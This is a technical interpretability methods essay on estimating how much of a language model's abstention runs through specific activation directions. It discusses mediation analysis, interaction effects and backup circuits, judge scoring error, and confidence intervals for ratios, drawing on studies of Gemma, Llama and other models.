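| Formula | Both mediators | Confidence redistribution only |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect / total | 93% | 67% |
| Indirect / sum of all paths | 71% | 50% |
| 1 − direct / total | 61% | |

Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis*, tested these formulas on simulated data with a true proportion of 0.375. With a continuous mediator and an outcome that occurred half the time, the first formula overestimated the proportion by 0.03 on average, the third underestimated it by 0.04, and the second was almost exactly right. They recommend the second formula, which reduces the 67.1% to about 50%.

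### A share of what?

The percentage describes the same thing even if the formula changes. The installation and removal shares start from the difference between a known and an unknown question. In the steering experiment, the researchers set the push themselves, so their percentage doesn't measure how the question normally affects the projection.

Suppose each known question and its unknown partner naturally had the same projection onto the steering direction. Swapping their projections would change nothing, so both shares would be zero. Steering could still move abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, and confidence could still account for 67.1% of that effect in the regression.

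### Mediators too close to the outcome

Confidence redistribution is also almost the same thing as abstention. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so, as long as it replied with one of the five option numbers, it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every real option. The margin is the probability of the most probable real option minus that of the abstain option, so Gemma abstained when the margin was negative. The mediator is the change in the margin under steering, so adding it to the unsteered margin determines whether the steered model abstained.

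An edit along any direction can change the reply only by changing the margin. The true share of its effect that passes through the margin is therefore 100%, just as all of a drug's effect on whether a patient has a fever passes through the patient's temperature. So a high percentage doesn't show that this direction represents confidence.

The regression estimate is below 100%, but it could be below 100% even if all of steering's effect went through the margin, because the regression includes the change in the margin but not its starting value. Suppose that steering raises the margin more on some questions than on others, and that a rise 3 points above average usually goes with a starting margin 1 point below average. Such a question ends only 2 points above average. If the final margin were the outcome, the regression would attribute two thirds of steering's effect to the mediator and count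 the other third as direct, although none of the effect bypasses the margin.

The policy mediator has a different problem, because the researchers fitted its curves to the same replies that the mediator then helps to predict. The curves also use only the probability of the best real option. If steering raises the probability of the abstain option without changing that of the best real option, the model abstains more at the same measured confidence, and the curve moves. The first mediator also counts this change, as confidence redistribution. Kumaran and colleagues treat the two mediators as separate pathways because the correlation between them is only −0.24.

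The size of the policy path is also hard to interpret. One unit of steering moves this mediator by 0.38 percentage points, so the full steering range moves it by about 1.5 points, while abstention changes by 59.5 points. The path reaches 26.2% only because the mediator's coefficient, 56.6, is so large. If moving the curve by 1 point changed abstention by 1 point, the coefficient would be about 5 near the unsteered abstention rate. The regression is probably attributing other effects of steering to the policy mediator.

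### What controlling the push does not control

Kumaran and colleagues state two assumptions, that nothing confounds steering with abstention and that steering changes confidence before confidence changes the reply. The first holds because they chose the steering strength. But they measured the two mediators rather than setting them, so something else could still affect both a mediator and the reply.

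Question difficulty is one possible confounder. When the regression included it, confidence redistribution accounted for 71.0% of the total effect, or 67% using the formula that Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues recommend. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this check doesn't cover other internal signals that steering changes along with confidence.

To measure a share of ordinary abstention for the same direction, a researcher could run Che and Li's swap at the steered layer.

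### Evidence for more than one confidence signal

The steering result doesn't depend on the mediation analysis. Steering in one direction raised abstention and steering in the other lowered it, which is hard to explain as general disturbance of the network. Between the two extremes, wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to 43% because the model attempted many more questions. Its accuracy on attempted questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

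The study also provides evidence that abstention depends on more than one kind of confidence. Verbal confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75), but adding either measure to a regression that already included the other improved the prediction of Phase 2 abstention. The table gives the pseudo-R² values, all with controls for features of the question.

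| Model | Controls only | With calibrated confidence | With verbal confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43, so a mediation analysis that recorded just one could count much of the other's influence as a direct effect.

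Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1. The probes explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% of the variance in verbal confidence, and most of the variance they explained in each measure could not be predicted from the other measure. Even after the researchers controlled for both confidence measures, the activations predicted whether Gemma would abstain in Phase 2, with an AUC of 0.77. Difficulty, topic and the spread of probability over the four options explained little of this remaining signal, and the researchers don't know what it represents. Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, so Gemma may not use all of this information when it abstains.

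In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The ten-step verbal rating predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC 0.05 to 0.26 higher across four models and two sets of questions. For calibrated confidence, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14.

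Kumaran points out that this gap could arise even if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, provided the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. In Gemma 4 31B, steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

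## Backup routes, interactions and more than one direction

Kumaran and colleagues found at least two confidence signals that help predict whether a model abstains. When several directions matter, the shares measured for each one usually don't add up to 1, because one direction may be able to replace another, or may have no effect without it.

### Either signal, or both

Suppose two directions, p and q, both have a projection of 1 on unknown questions and 0 on known ones. One model abstains if either projection is 1, and another abstains only if both are.

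| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Known, unedited | Answers | Answers |
| Known, after installing p | Abstains | Answers |
| Unknown, after removing p | Abstains | Answers |
| Unknown, unedited | Abstains | Abstains |
| Installation share of p | 1 | 0 |
| Removal share of p | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

q has the same shares as p, so the two installation shares add up to 2 in the first model and 0 in the second, and the two removal shares add up to 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Each sum would be 1 if the effect of each direction did not depend on the other. Swapping both directions at once gives a share of 1 for both edits in both models.

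Mueller illustrates the first model with two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at the same bottle. If both rocks hit at once, stopping only one child would not save the bottle, a case philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed, the case is called preemption. The shares are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether a backup signal was active all along or took over only after the edit.

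As of 2024, Mueller knew of cases of preemption in language models but no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination. When several causes push a network toward the same output, their effects more often add up, so each cause has a measurable effect. To avoid missing redundant causes, Mueller recommends both switching off active components and switching on inactive ones. Removal and installation do both, using values the model produces naturally.

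### Why transformers have interactions

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that information can therefore bypass any component. Later layers take the sum as input, and their response to one part of it can depend on the rest.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove how large the resulting interaction can be. Let δM be the change in a component's output when one question replaces another, and let δB be the change in its bypass. Then

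|interaction| ≤ |δM| × |δB| × maximum curvature

Curvature measures how quickly the later layers' response to one change varies as the other change is made. Suppose a model's score is m × b, and both numbers start at zero. Raising only m by 2 or only b by 3 leaves the score at zero, but raising both brings it to 6, so the whole effect is interaction. The curvature is 1, so the bound is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. If b rises by only 0.3, the interaction falls to 0.6. If the score is m + b instead, the curvature and the interaction are both zero, however large the changes are.

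The same argument applies to a direction, with δM as the change in projection. But it requires an output that changes smoothly, such as a difference in logits, so it doesn't bound the interaction when the output is an abstention rate.

The bound suggests interactions should be small when two prompts are very similar. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in GPT-2 small in both directions and ranked the heads by the effect in each direction. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

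| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Verb agreement, one word changed from singular to plural | 0.996 |
| Choosing between two names, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one pronoun changed | 0.603 |
| Completing a year so that it is later than another | 0.513 |
| Choosing between two names, all names replaced | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 for the last task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. In those cases, a head's importance for installation barely predicts its importance for removal.

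Che and Li's verb agreement results fit this pattern, since the installation and removal shares were both about 0.95. Swapping a known name for an unknown one probably changes the activations more than adding a plural ending does, so researchers studying abstention have more reason to expect interactions.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from ordinary programs, and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A method that identifies the right components in tests on such artificial models may still fail in a trained one.

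### A head whose effect nearly disappears

The clearest example comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with whichever name has appeared only once. Attention heads called name movers copy that name to the end of the sentence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each normal sentence with an altered one in which no name appears twice.

Copying the output of one name mover head from the normal sentence into the altered one raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.58 logits, the largest effect of any of the 144 heads. Copying its output from the altered sentence into the normal one lowered the preference by only 0.29 logits, the twelfth-largest effect. The interaction was therefore −2.28.

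Self-repair is a network's tendency to compensate for a missing component. GPT-2 has backup heads that contribute more after researchers disable the name movers. One of them raised the preference for the right name by 0.05 logits in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers. Another head lowered the preference by 1.25 logits in the intact model but raised it by 0.27 without the name movers.

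A negative interaction doesn't identify a particular backup, though. Four of the heads that earlier researchers labeled as backups had negative interactions, but three of those four had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were active. Determining which component replaces which requires disabling them together.

Apparent self-repair can also occur without a backup. Suppose an early signal adds 1 logit in favor of abstaining, and a later component always subtracts 40% of that signal. Removing the signal also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6. Installing the signal raises the score by the same 0.6. The later component shrinks both effects equally and creates no interaction, so it can't explain a large difference between the installation and removal shares.

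*Every Ablation Is a Dose: Counterweights and the Semblance of Self-Repair* (2026) fits straight lines to the responses of later directions in models including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For one direction in Llama, the line accounts for 97% of the variation. Where later layers respond linearly, they produce less interaction than a backup that switches on only when needed.

Opposing components can also make a part seem more important than the whole. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known naming circuit, the preference for the right name fell by 4.75 logits, but it fell by only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads. The other 118 heads favor the right name when the circuit is intact but push toward the wrong one when it isn't. A part's share of the total effect can therefore exceed 1 even if nobody trained a direction to have a large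 effect.

### Reading the Llama and Gemma results

Che and Li's difference-of-means direction had an installation share of 0.89 and a removal share of 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.27 and 0.61 in Gemma 2 2B. The published results imply interactions of −0.83 of the total effect for Llama and +0.34 for Gemma, though Che and Li do not report these figures themselves.

In Llama, either signal alone seems to be enough to make the model abstain. Raising the projection usually makes it abstain, but lowering the projection on an unknown question rarely makes it answer, presumably because something else still pushes it toward abstaining. Gemma seems closer to needing both signals, since its projection matters more when the rest of the network is also responding to an unknown name.

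This is a reasonable first reading, but the same numbers could arise if the effects of the direction and its bypass simply add up. If we assume that each adds a fixed number of logits in favor of abstaining and apply this to all the pairs, we get a prediction of about 373 abstentions on Llama's 400 unknown questions, far more than the 299 observed. For Gemma, the prediction is 73 of 148, fewer than the 86 observed.

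Now suppose that neither signal affects some pairs, so that 100 of the 400 pairs in Llama produce an answer in all four runs, and 38 of the 148 in Gemma produce an abstention in all four. The table gives the abstentions among the remaining pairs.

| Abstentions | Llama, of 300 | Gemma, of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Known, unedited | 120 | 7 |
| Known, after installation | 280 | 18 |
| Unknown, after removal | 287 | 23 |
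| Unknown, predicted by adding logits | 299.4 | 47.5 |
| Unknown, observed | 299 | 48 |

Addition now predicts both results almost exactly. So the opposite interactions may reflect different mixtures of questions, even if the two models combine their signals in the same way. The close fit isn't evidence that this explanation is right, because the number of unresponsive pairs was chosen to fit the one result the prediction had to match.

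The replies to individual pairs could be used to test this explanation. If it is correct, nearly all of the 101 unknown questions that Llama answered without editing must belong to pairs that it also answered in the other three runs. About 38 of the 45 known questions on which Gemma abstained must belong to pairs on which it abstained every time.

Two other explanations are specific to Llama. Removal may leave copies of the uncertainty signal at later tokens, while installation still affects the reply through the information that later layers take from the name. The backup would then be a second copy of the same signal rather than a second kind of uncertainty. Installation could also activate a hidden pathway, which would make 0.89 too high.

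Gemma's result could arise because a recalled answer competes with abstention, which would weaken the projection's effect on known questions. The second requirement for abstention would then be the absence of a recalled answer, which may not correspond to any uncertainty direction.

### Hallucination neurons

If single directions often have backups, studies that look for the parts of a model associated with hallucination should find many that carry similar information. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to find the opposite. The study trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was a hallucination from the contributions of individual neurons (single numbers inside the MLPs). A penalty set most of the classifiers' weights to zero, so each used at most 0.35 neurons per thousand.

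On new trivia questions, these small sets of neurons classified answers with 70% to 84% accuracy in six models, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. They usually worked on questions about invented things too, but in Llama 3.1 8B their accuracy on those questions was 43%, below the 51% for random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models accept more false premises, misleading passages, mistaken objections from users and harmful requests. The neurons therefore seem to affect a general tendency to comply, and answering without knowledge may be one example of it. Because the factors don't come from matched questions, the effects don't measure what share of hallucination runs through these neurons.

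A small set of neurons can predict hallucination even when other neurons also carry the information. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for predictive neurons among the 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B. They selected 22 across three sets of questions, and 19 of those correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method had not selected.

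When several inputs carry nearly the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Refitting on resampled data gave sets of neurons with an average overlap of only 0.45 to 0.69 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). With a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons were among the top choices. No neuron was selected for all three groups of questions, although classifiers trained on one group still worked to some degree on the others.

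The neurons also had little effect on behavior. Switching off nine of them lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, switching off seven neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points. Cavus and colleagues counted explicit refusals as incorrect, so a fall in accuracy could mean more abstention, more wrong answers or general damage.

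Correlated neurons aren't necessarily backups for one another. If ten neurons always rise together and each adds a tenth of the effect, each has an installation share and a removal share of 0.1, and there is no interaction. If any one of the ten is enough to produce the full effect, each has an installation share of 1 and a removal share of 0. The correlations are the same in both cases, so we can only distinguish them by intervening on the neurons.

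### More than one kind of abstention

A model may also need different directions for different reasons to abstain. Itai and colleagues computed separate directions in Qwen3-4B for questions about invented entities, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine between the invented-entity and ambiguity directions was 0.163. This overlap is small but larger than expected by chance, since random directions in this model typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero.

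Steering along one direction also affected the other kind of question. For example, subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less on invented entities. For harmful requests, the third case in which the model abstains, steering along the missing-knowledge direction affected responses, but steering along the ambiguity direction left them almost unchanged.

A small overlap between the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge could explain the effect between them. Itai and colleagues used pushes of length 16. With a cosine of 0.163, such a push along one direction also moves the projection onto the other by about 2.6. Alternatively, each direction could influence abstention through its own route. Swapping one projection while holding the other fixed could distinguish these possibilities.

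Either way, a direction fitted to invented entities may have a much smaller share for ambiguous questions.

### Two routes to a truthfulness signal

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, looked for different routes by which information about an answer's truth reaches a probe. They tested 12 models on four sets of questions. For each answer, they blocked later tokens from attending to the question's main words and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed. They called the signal question-anchored if it did and answer-anchored if it didn't.

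Sorting answers by whether the verdict changes guarantees some difference between the groups, but two further tests gave similar results. Replacing the question's main words with those of another question changed verdicts much more often in the question-anchored group. Removing the question and giving the model only its own answer barely changed verdicts in the answer-anchored group. Question-anchored signals were more common for well-known entities, and answer-anchored signals were more common for obscure ones.

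A single probe can therefore rely on different information for different questions. But the probe's output is distinct from the model's behavior, and Luo and colleagues excluded replies in which the model refused to answer. An answer-anchored signal appears only after the model has written an answer, so it can't influence whether the reply opens with an answer or an apology. It could still matter in a model that drafts an answer and then reconsiders it.

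### Shared components for recall and confidence

Several signals may also come from the same components. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (*SCIURus*, 2025) trained probes to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, and then tested whether edits that damaged or restored the model's answers also changed the probes' estimates.

In one test, researchers erased the subject of a question and restored the model's internal state one location at a time. The probability of the correct answer and the probe's estimate usually recovered at the same locations. Across eight models, the change in one generally explained more than 60% of the variation in the other. In another test, they disabled one attention or MLP layer at a time. The correlation was weaker, with a median R² of 0.33, but it exceeded chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

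These results suggest that confidence is partly a by-product of recall and doesn't come from a separate uncertainty system. If so, replacing a known name with an unknown one would change both the projection and the recalled answer. A swap separates these two changes, so an interaction between them can appear. But as in the study of two pathways, the measured confidence was a probe's output, so the test doesn't show that the model uses it to abstain.

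### Why variance is not a share of behavior

Some studies measure how much of a hallucination signal's variance lies along one direction. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about images. They defined hallucination as answering "yes" when asked about an object that wasn't in the picture. In each component they linked to hallucination, the leading direction captured 45% to 69% of the signal's variance.

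This percentage says nothing about how strongly later layers respond to that direction. Suppose a hallucination changes two numbers in an activation by 3 and 2. The first number accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the squared length of the change. If the later layers compute

score = 0.1 × first + 1 × second

then the first number contributes 0.3 of the 2.3-point change in the score, or 13%. If they read only the first number, it contributes 100%. The activations are the same in both cases.

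Liu and colleagues treat the 45% to 69% as a limit on what one fixed direction can do, but the example shows it is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Their intervention results are more informative. Removing each component's difference-of-means direction didn't reduce hallucination in any of three models. Scaling down the components' whole outputs reduced it by 40% to 76% across five models, although in one model only after the researchers limited the edit to the ten strongest components. This suggests those directions missed most of what mattered, but another direction might have done better. The task also concerns visual evidence rather than missing knowledge.

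### Editing several directions together

Joint patching changes several components or directions in the same run. Comparing the result with the separate effects can reveal backups. When either p or q is enough for abstention, removing one alone changes nothing and removing both eliminates the whole effect, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 1. When both are needed, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so the joint effect is 1 less than the sum. These differences have the opposite sign to the interactions in the first table. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both quantities, so readers have to check which one a number refers to.

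Liu and colleagues restored all the components in a pathway at once, which needs only one extra run per question. They then divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the components' separate effects. The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 and averaged 0.32, which they interpret as strong redundancy.

Opposing effects could produce similar ratios without any redundancy. In one of the two pathways, 61% to 83% of the separate effects were positive when the model answered correctly. If the effects were equally large and simply added up, the positive and negative ones would partly cancel, and the ratio would be between 0.22 and 0.66. A chain of components that pass on the same signal also lowers the ratio, because restoring any one of them can restore the final output.

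When two directions overlap, adding one also changes the projection onto the other, so joint edits have to account for the overlap. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the projections onto two directions of length 1 by 5 each, and their cosine is 0.163. Adding 5 times each direction would raise each projection by 5.8. The correct multiple is 5 / 1.163, or about 4.3.

### Averaging over every order

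The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint effect among the signals so that their shares add up to the total. To compute it, we start with the known question and replace the signals' values one at a time with those from the unknown question, until all are replaced. Each signal's share is the change its replacement causes, averaged over every possible order.

With two signals, p has a Shapley value of 0.5 whether either signal is enough or both are needed, because it gets all the credit in one order and none in the other. When the two parts are a direction and its entire bypass, the direction's Shapley value is the average of its installation and removal shares, which hides the difference between Llama and Gemma.

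It is more useful with three or more signals. Suppose a model abstains if r is high and at least one of p and q is also high.

| Signal | Installation share | Removal share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| q | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Neither single edit detects p, because installing it has no effect without r and removing it has no effect while q remains. A direction can therefore be part of the mechanism even if both its shares are zero. The small shares of the two published entity latents in Gemma are consistent with this but aren't evidence for it. Swapping both latents together would be a simple first test.

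An exact Shapley calculation requires testing every combination of edits. Ten directions have 1,024 combinations, so a test with 400 matched pairs would need 409,600 replies. Twenty directions have more than a million combinations for each pair. Sampling 50 random orders reduces that to about 1,000 runs per pair but adds some noise. The result also depends on which directions are included, since two near copies of the same direction split the credit between them.

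Llama 3 8B has 64 attention and MLP layers, so testing every combination of them would take about 18 billion billion runs. A method called COAR needs far fewer. It disables random sets of components and uses regression to estimate the average effect of each component. Teplica and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pairing of model and question set, disabling each component with a probability of 20%.

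Unlike the Shapley value, this method can distinguish the two simple models. If either p or q is enough for abstention, disabling p matters only in the 20% of trials where q is also disabled, so its estimated effect is 0.2. If both are needed, disabling p matters in the 80% of trials where q still works, so the estimate is 0.8. With a 50% chance of disabling each component, both estimates would be 0.5, so studies have to report the probability they used.

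## Scoring answers and putting an interval on the fraction

Every abstention rate depends on a rule for deciding which replies count as abstentions. Che and Li scored the replies from their steering test with two rules. The first is string matching, which checks for set phrases that usually signal an abstention. The second uses a language model as a judge, which picks one of six categories given the question and the reply.

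| Abstentions, of 400 | Before steering | After steering | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 130 | 369 | 59.75 |
| Rubric-based judge | 132 | 316 | 46 |

The two rules almost agree on the unedited replies but differ by 53 on the steered ones, so checking a rule only on unedited replies would not have revealed the problem. Steering presumably produced many replies that contain a phrase expressing doubt but still give an answer.

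The judge is the better of the two. On 574 replies that two people had also labeled, its balanced accuracy was 0.94. Balanced accuracy is the average of two fractions: the fraction of abstentions labeled correctly and the fraction of other replies labeled correctly. The two people agreed on which of the six labels to give 89% of the time.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A scoring rule's sensitivity is the fraction of real abstentions that it counts, and its specificity is the fraction of other replies that it correctly leaves out. The measured rate is

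sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this formula to study comparisons between models. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. For Che and Li's judge, J is about 0.88.

Equal error therefore shrinks an edit's effect and the total effect by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The table applies a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 to the running example. In the last column, installation also makes the model's answers sound more doubtful, so specificity falls to 0.90 in that run only.

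| | True | Equal error | More false alarms after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, unedited | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Known, after installation | 30% | 30.5% | 34% |
| Unknown, after removal | 45% | 43.25% | 43.25% |
| Unknown, unedited | 70% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Total effect, in points | 50 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Installation share | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Removal share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An edit can also make a scoring rule miss abstentions. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered models toward refusing harmful requests and compared a keyword scorer with an independent judge on 160 replies. The scorer and judge agreed on 78% of replies overall, but on only 60% at the second-strongest steering and 50% at the strongest, where the text often collapsed into repetition. Half of the replies at each strength were refusals, so a scorer that missed every refusal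 would get 50%.

Style differences between models have a similar effect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that a base version of Gemma refused 0.4% of harmless requests according to string matching and 3.2% according to a safety classifier. For the fine-tuned versions, string matching usually gave the higher rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for such errors by having people label a sample of the replies. The sample gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and then

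corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J

Applying one correction to all four runs can't fix an error in the share, because it rescales every difference by the same factor. With the values 0.90 and 0.95, the last column's total effect becomes 50 points and its installation effect 14.1, so the share is still 0.28. The labeled sample has to include replies from each run, and the labelers shouldn't know which run a reply came from.

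Fiedler gives an example in which a shared correction made a judge's error worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, whose J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. A method that used separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, so even separate labels don't give a reliable estimate of the gap when the judge is this poor.

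Without human labels, a researcher can still calculate how unequal the errors would have to be to explain a result. VanderWeele and Li (2018) develop this approach in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*. In the last column, installation appears to raise abstention by 12 points. A false-alarm rate of 20% after installation, instead of 5%, would produce that increase even if installation had no effect on abstention.

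### Mixed answers

Some replies express doubt about the question but still answer it, such as "I have no record of a Michael Batkin, but he may play pickleball." Che and Li's rubric does not count a reply as an abstention if it supplies an answer, however much it hedges. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. Its judge and a human disagreed only twice, both times about whether a refusal was partial or full.

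People disagree about such replies too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled a model's replies to 450 prompts and disagreed on about 11% of them, including replies that corrected the question's premise, which is a common way to respond to a question about an invented entity. A trained classifier matched their consensus on 96.3% of the replies, and string matching did so on 90.0%.

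The scoring of mixed answers can change a share considerably. Suppose installation adds 10 clear abstentions and 6 mixed answers per 100 known questions, the unedited runs contain no mixed answers, and the total effect is 50 points. The installation share is 0.20 if mixed answers don't count as abstentions, 0.26 if each counts as half, and 0.32 if they count fully. Reporting mixed answers as a separate category lets readers calculate all three.

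### First tokens or full answers

A researcher can measure the probability that the model's first token begins an abstention, instead of judging full replies. This adds no sampling noise and registers small changes. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first token's scores usually predict the full reply, but an edit can weaken that link. For example, the edited model may open with "Unfortunately" and then answer the question anyway by naming a sport. First-token results therefore need checking against full replies from both edited and unedited runs.

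The two kinds of measure can also rank edits differently. In Che and Li's verb agreement test, two methods of writing the same feature values produced the matched sentence's verb preference in 98.7% and 99.1% of pairs. The second method scored slightly higher, but its average error in the size of the preference was 1.48 logits, compared with 0.60 for the first.

In their detection tests, Cho and colleagues gave the model answers already labeled correct or incorrect, so they didn't have to score replies. That shows whether the activations distinguish the two, but not how the model would reply on its own. They note that extending the tests to free replies would require an automatic judge, and that the choice of judge can change the results substantially.

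### Intervals for a ratio

The simplest way to get an interval for a share is to resample the matched pairs. The researcher draws 148 pairs at random, with replacement, from the original 148, keeps each pair's four replies together, and recalculates the effect of the edit, the total effect and their ratio. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If some pairs are related, the researcher must resample whole groups. Che and Li's 232 verb pairs came from only 58 groups of nouns, so they resampled the groups.

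Recalculating both parts of the fraction matters because the total effect is also an estimate. Che and Li describe doing this, but their published intervals for the two entity latents equal the interval for the edit's effect divided by a fixed total effect of 27.7 points. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, calls this use of a fixed denominator the zero-variance method and advises against it because it often makes intervals too narrow. The problem hardly matters for these latents because their shares are so small that an error in the total effect barely changes them.

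Treating the total effect as fixed makes a visible difference when the share is larger. Dividing the interval for Gemma's difference-of-means removal effect by a fixed total of 27.7 would give 0.36 to 0.85, which is too wide; the published interval is 0.46 to 0.77. The abstention rate on unedited unknown questions enters both effects, so part of its error cancels in the ratio.

Fieller's method calculates an interval without resampling. Let N be the effect of the edit and T the total effect, with standard errors sN and sT and covariance c. A share r belongs in the 95% interval if N − r × T is not significantly different from zero:

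(N − rT)² ≤ 1.96² × (sN² − 2rc + r²sT²)

Two invented cases with zero covariance show how it behaves.

| N (standard error) | T (standard error) | Estimated share | Values in the 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (3) | 50 (4) | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| 3 (1) | 6 (4) | 0.50 | Below −1.54 or above 0.13 |

The second result is correct, though it looks like a mistake. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) explains it with a plot that has T on the horizontal axis, N on the vertical axis, and an ellipse around the estimate to show its uncertainty. A share is the slope of a line through the origin, and the confidence set contains the slopes of all such lines that touch the ellipse. When T could be zero, the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, so the set includes the steep positive and negative slopes of nearly vertical lines. If the ellipse contains the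 origin, every line through the origin touches it, and the set contains every possible share.

The ordinary bootstrap always gives a finite interval, which is misleading in such cases. Franz notes that if a method never gives an unbounded interval, its intervals can contain the true value far less often than the stated 95%. As a guide, Franz considers the ordinary bootstrap safe when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator's value. In Che and Li's tests, the standard error was about 14% of the denominator for Gemma and 5% for Llama.

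If the interval for the total effect includes zero, a study should report the effects in points and leave out the share. Che and Li ran their swaps only when that interval excluded zero. Franz warns that if cases where the share's interval is unbounded are discarded, the remaining intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time, so a study that tests many models should report how many it left out.

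### How many pairs a study needs

In each pair, an edit can turn an answer into an abstention (+1), turn an abstention into an answer (−1) or change nothing (0). If the edit changes a fraction f of the replies and the net change is small, the standard error of its effect over n pairs is about √(f/n). Dividing this by the total effect gives the standard error of the share, if we ignore error in the total effect.

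With 148 pairs, a total effect of 27.7 points and 10% of replies changing, the effect has a standard error of √(0.10/148) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. The standard error of the share is 2.6/27.7, or about 0.09. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 520 pairs, which still gives a 95% interval of ±0.10. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 2,000 pairs.

Installing the "unknown" latent's values changed 21 of 148 replies (14%), which gave a standard error of 0.11. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 730 pairs. A larger total effect greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. With Llama's total effect of 44.75 points and 10% of replies changing, 200 pairs would be enough.

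Inconsistent scoring adds label changes that the edit didn't cause. Che and Li limited this by giving identical replies to the same question the same label.

### Searching for a layer and comparing with chance

A researcher who measures the installation share at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and reports the largest estimate will tend to overstate the share. If the true share is 0.10 at every layer and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.09, the largest will average about 0.28. Neighboring layers give similar results, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

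Estimating the share on new pairs removes this bias but leaves a smaller sample. Che and Li used 100 of their 500 Llama pairs to choose the layer for the early edit in their rescue test and kept the other 400 for the estimates. They had only 148 pairs for Gemma because they first excluded 371 entities that they had used in other analyses.

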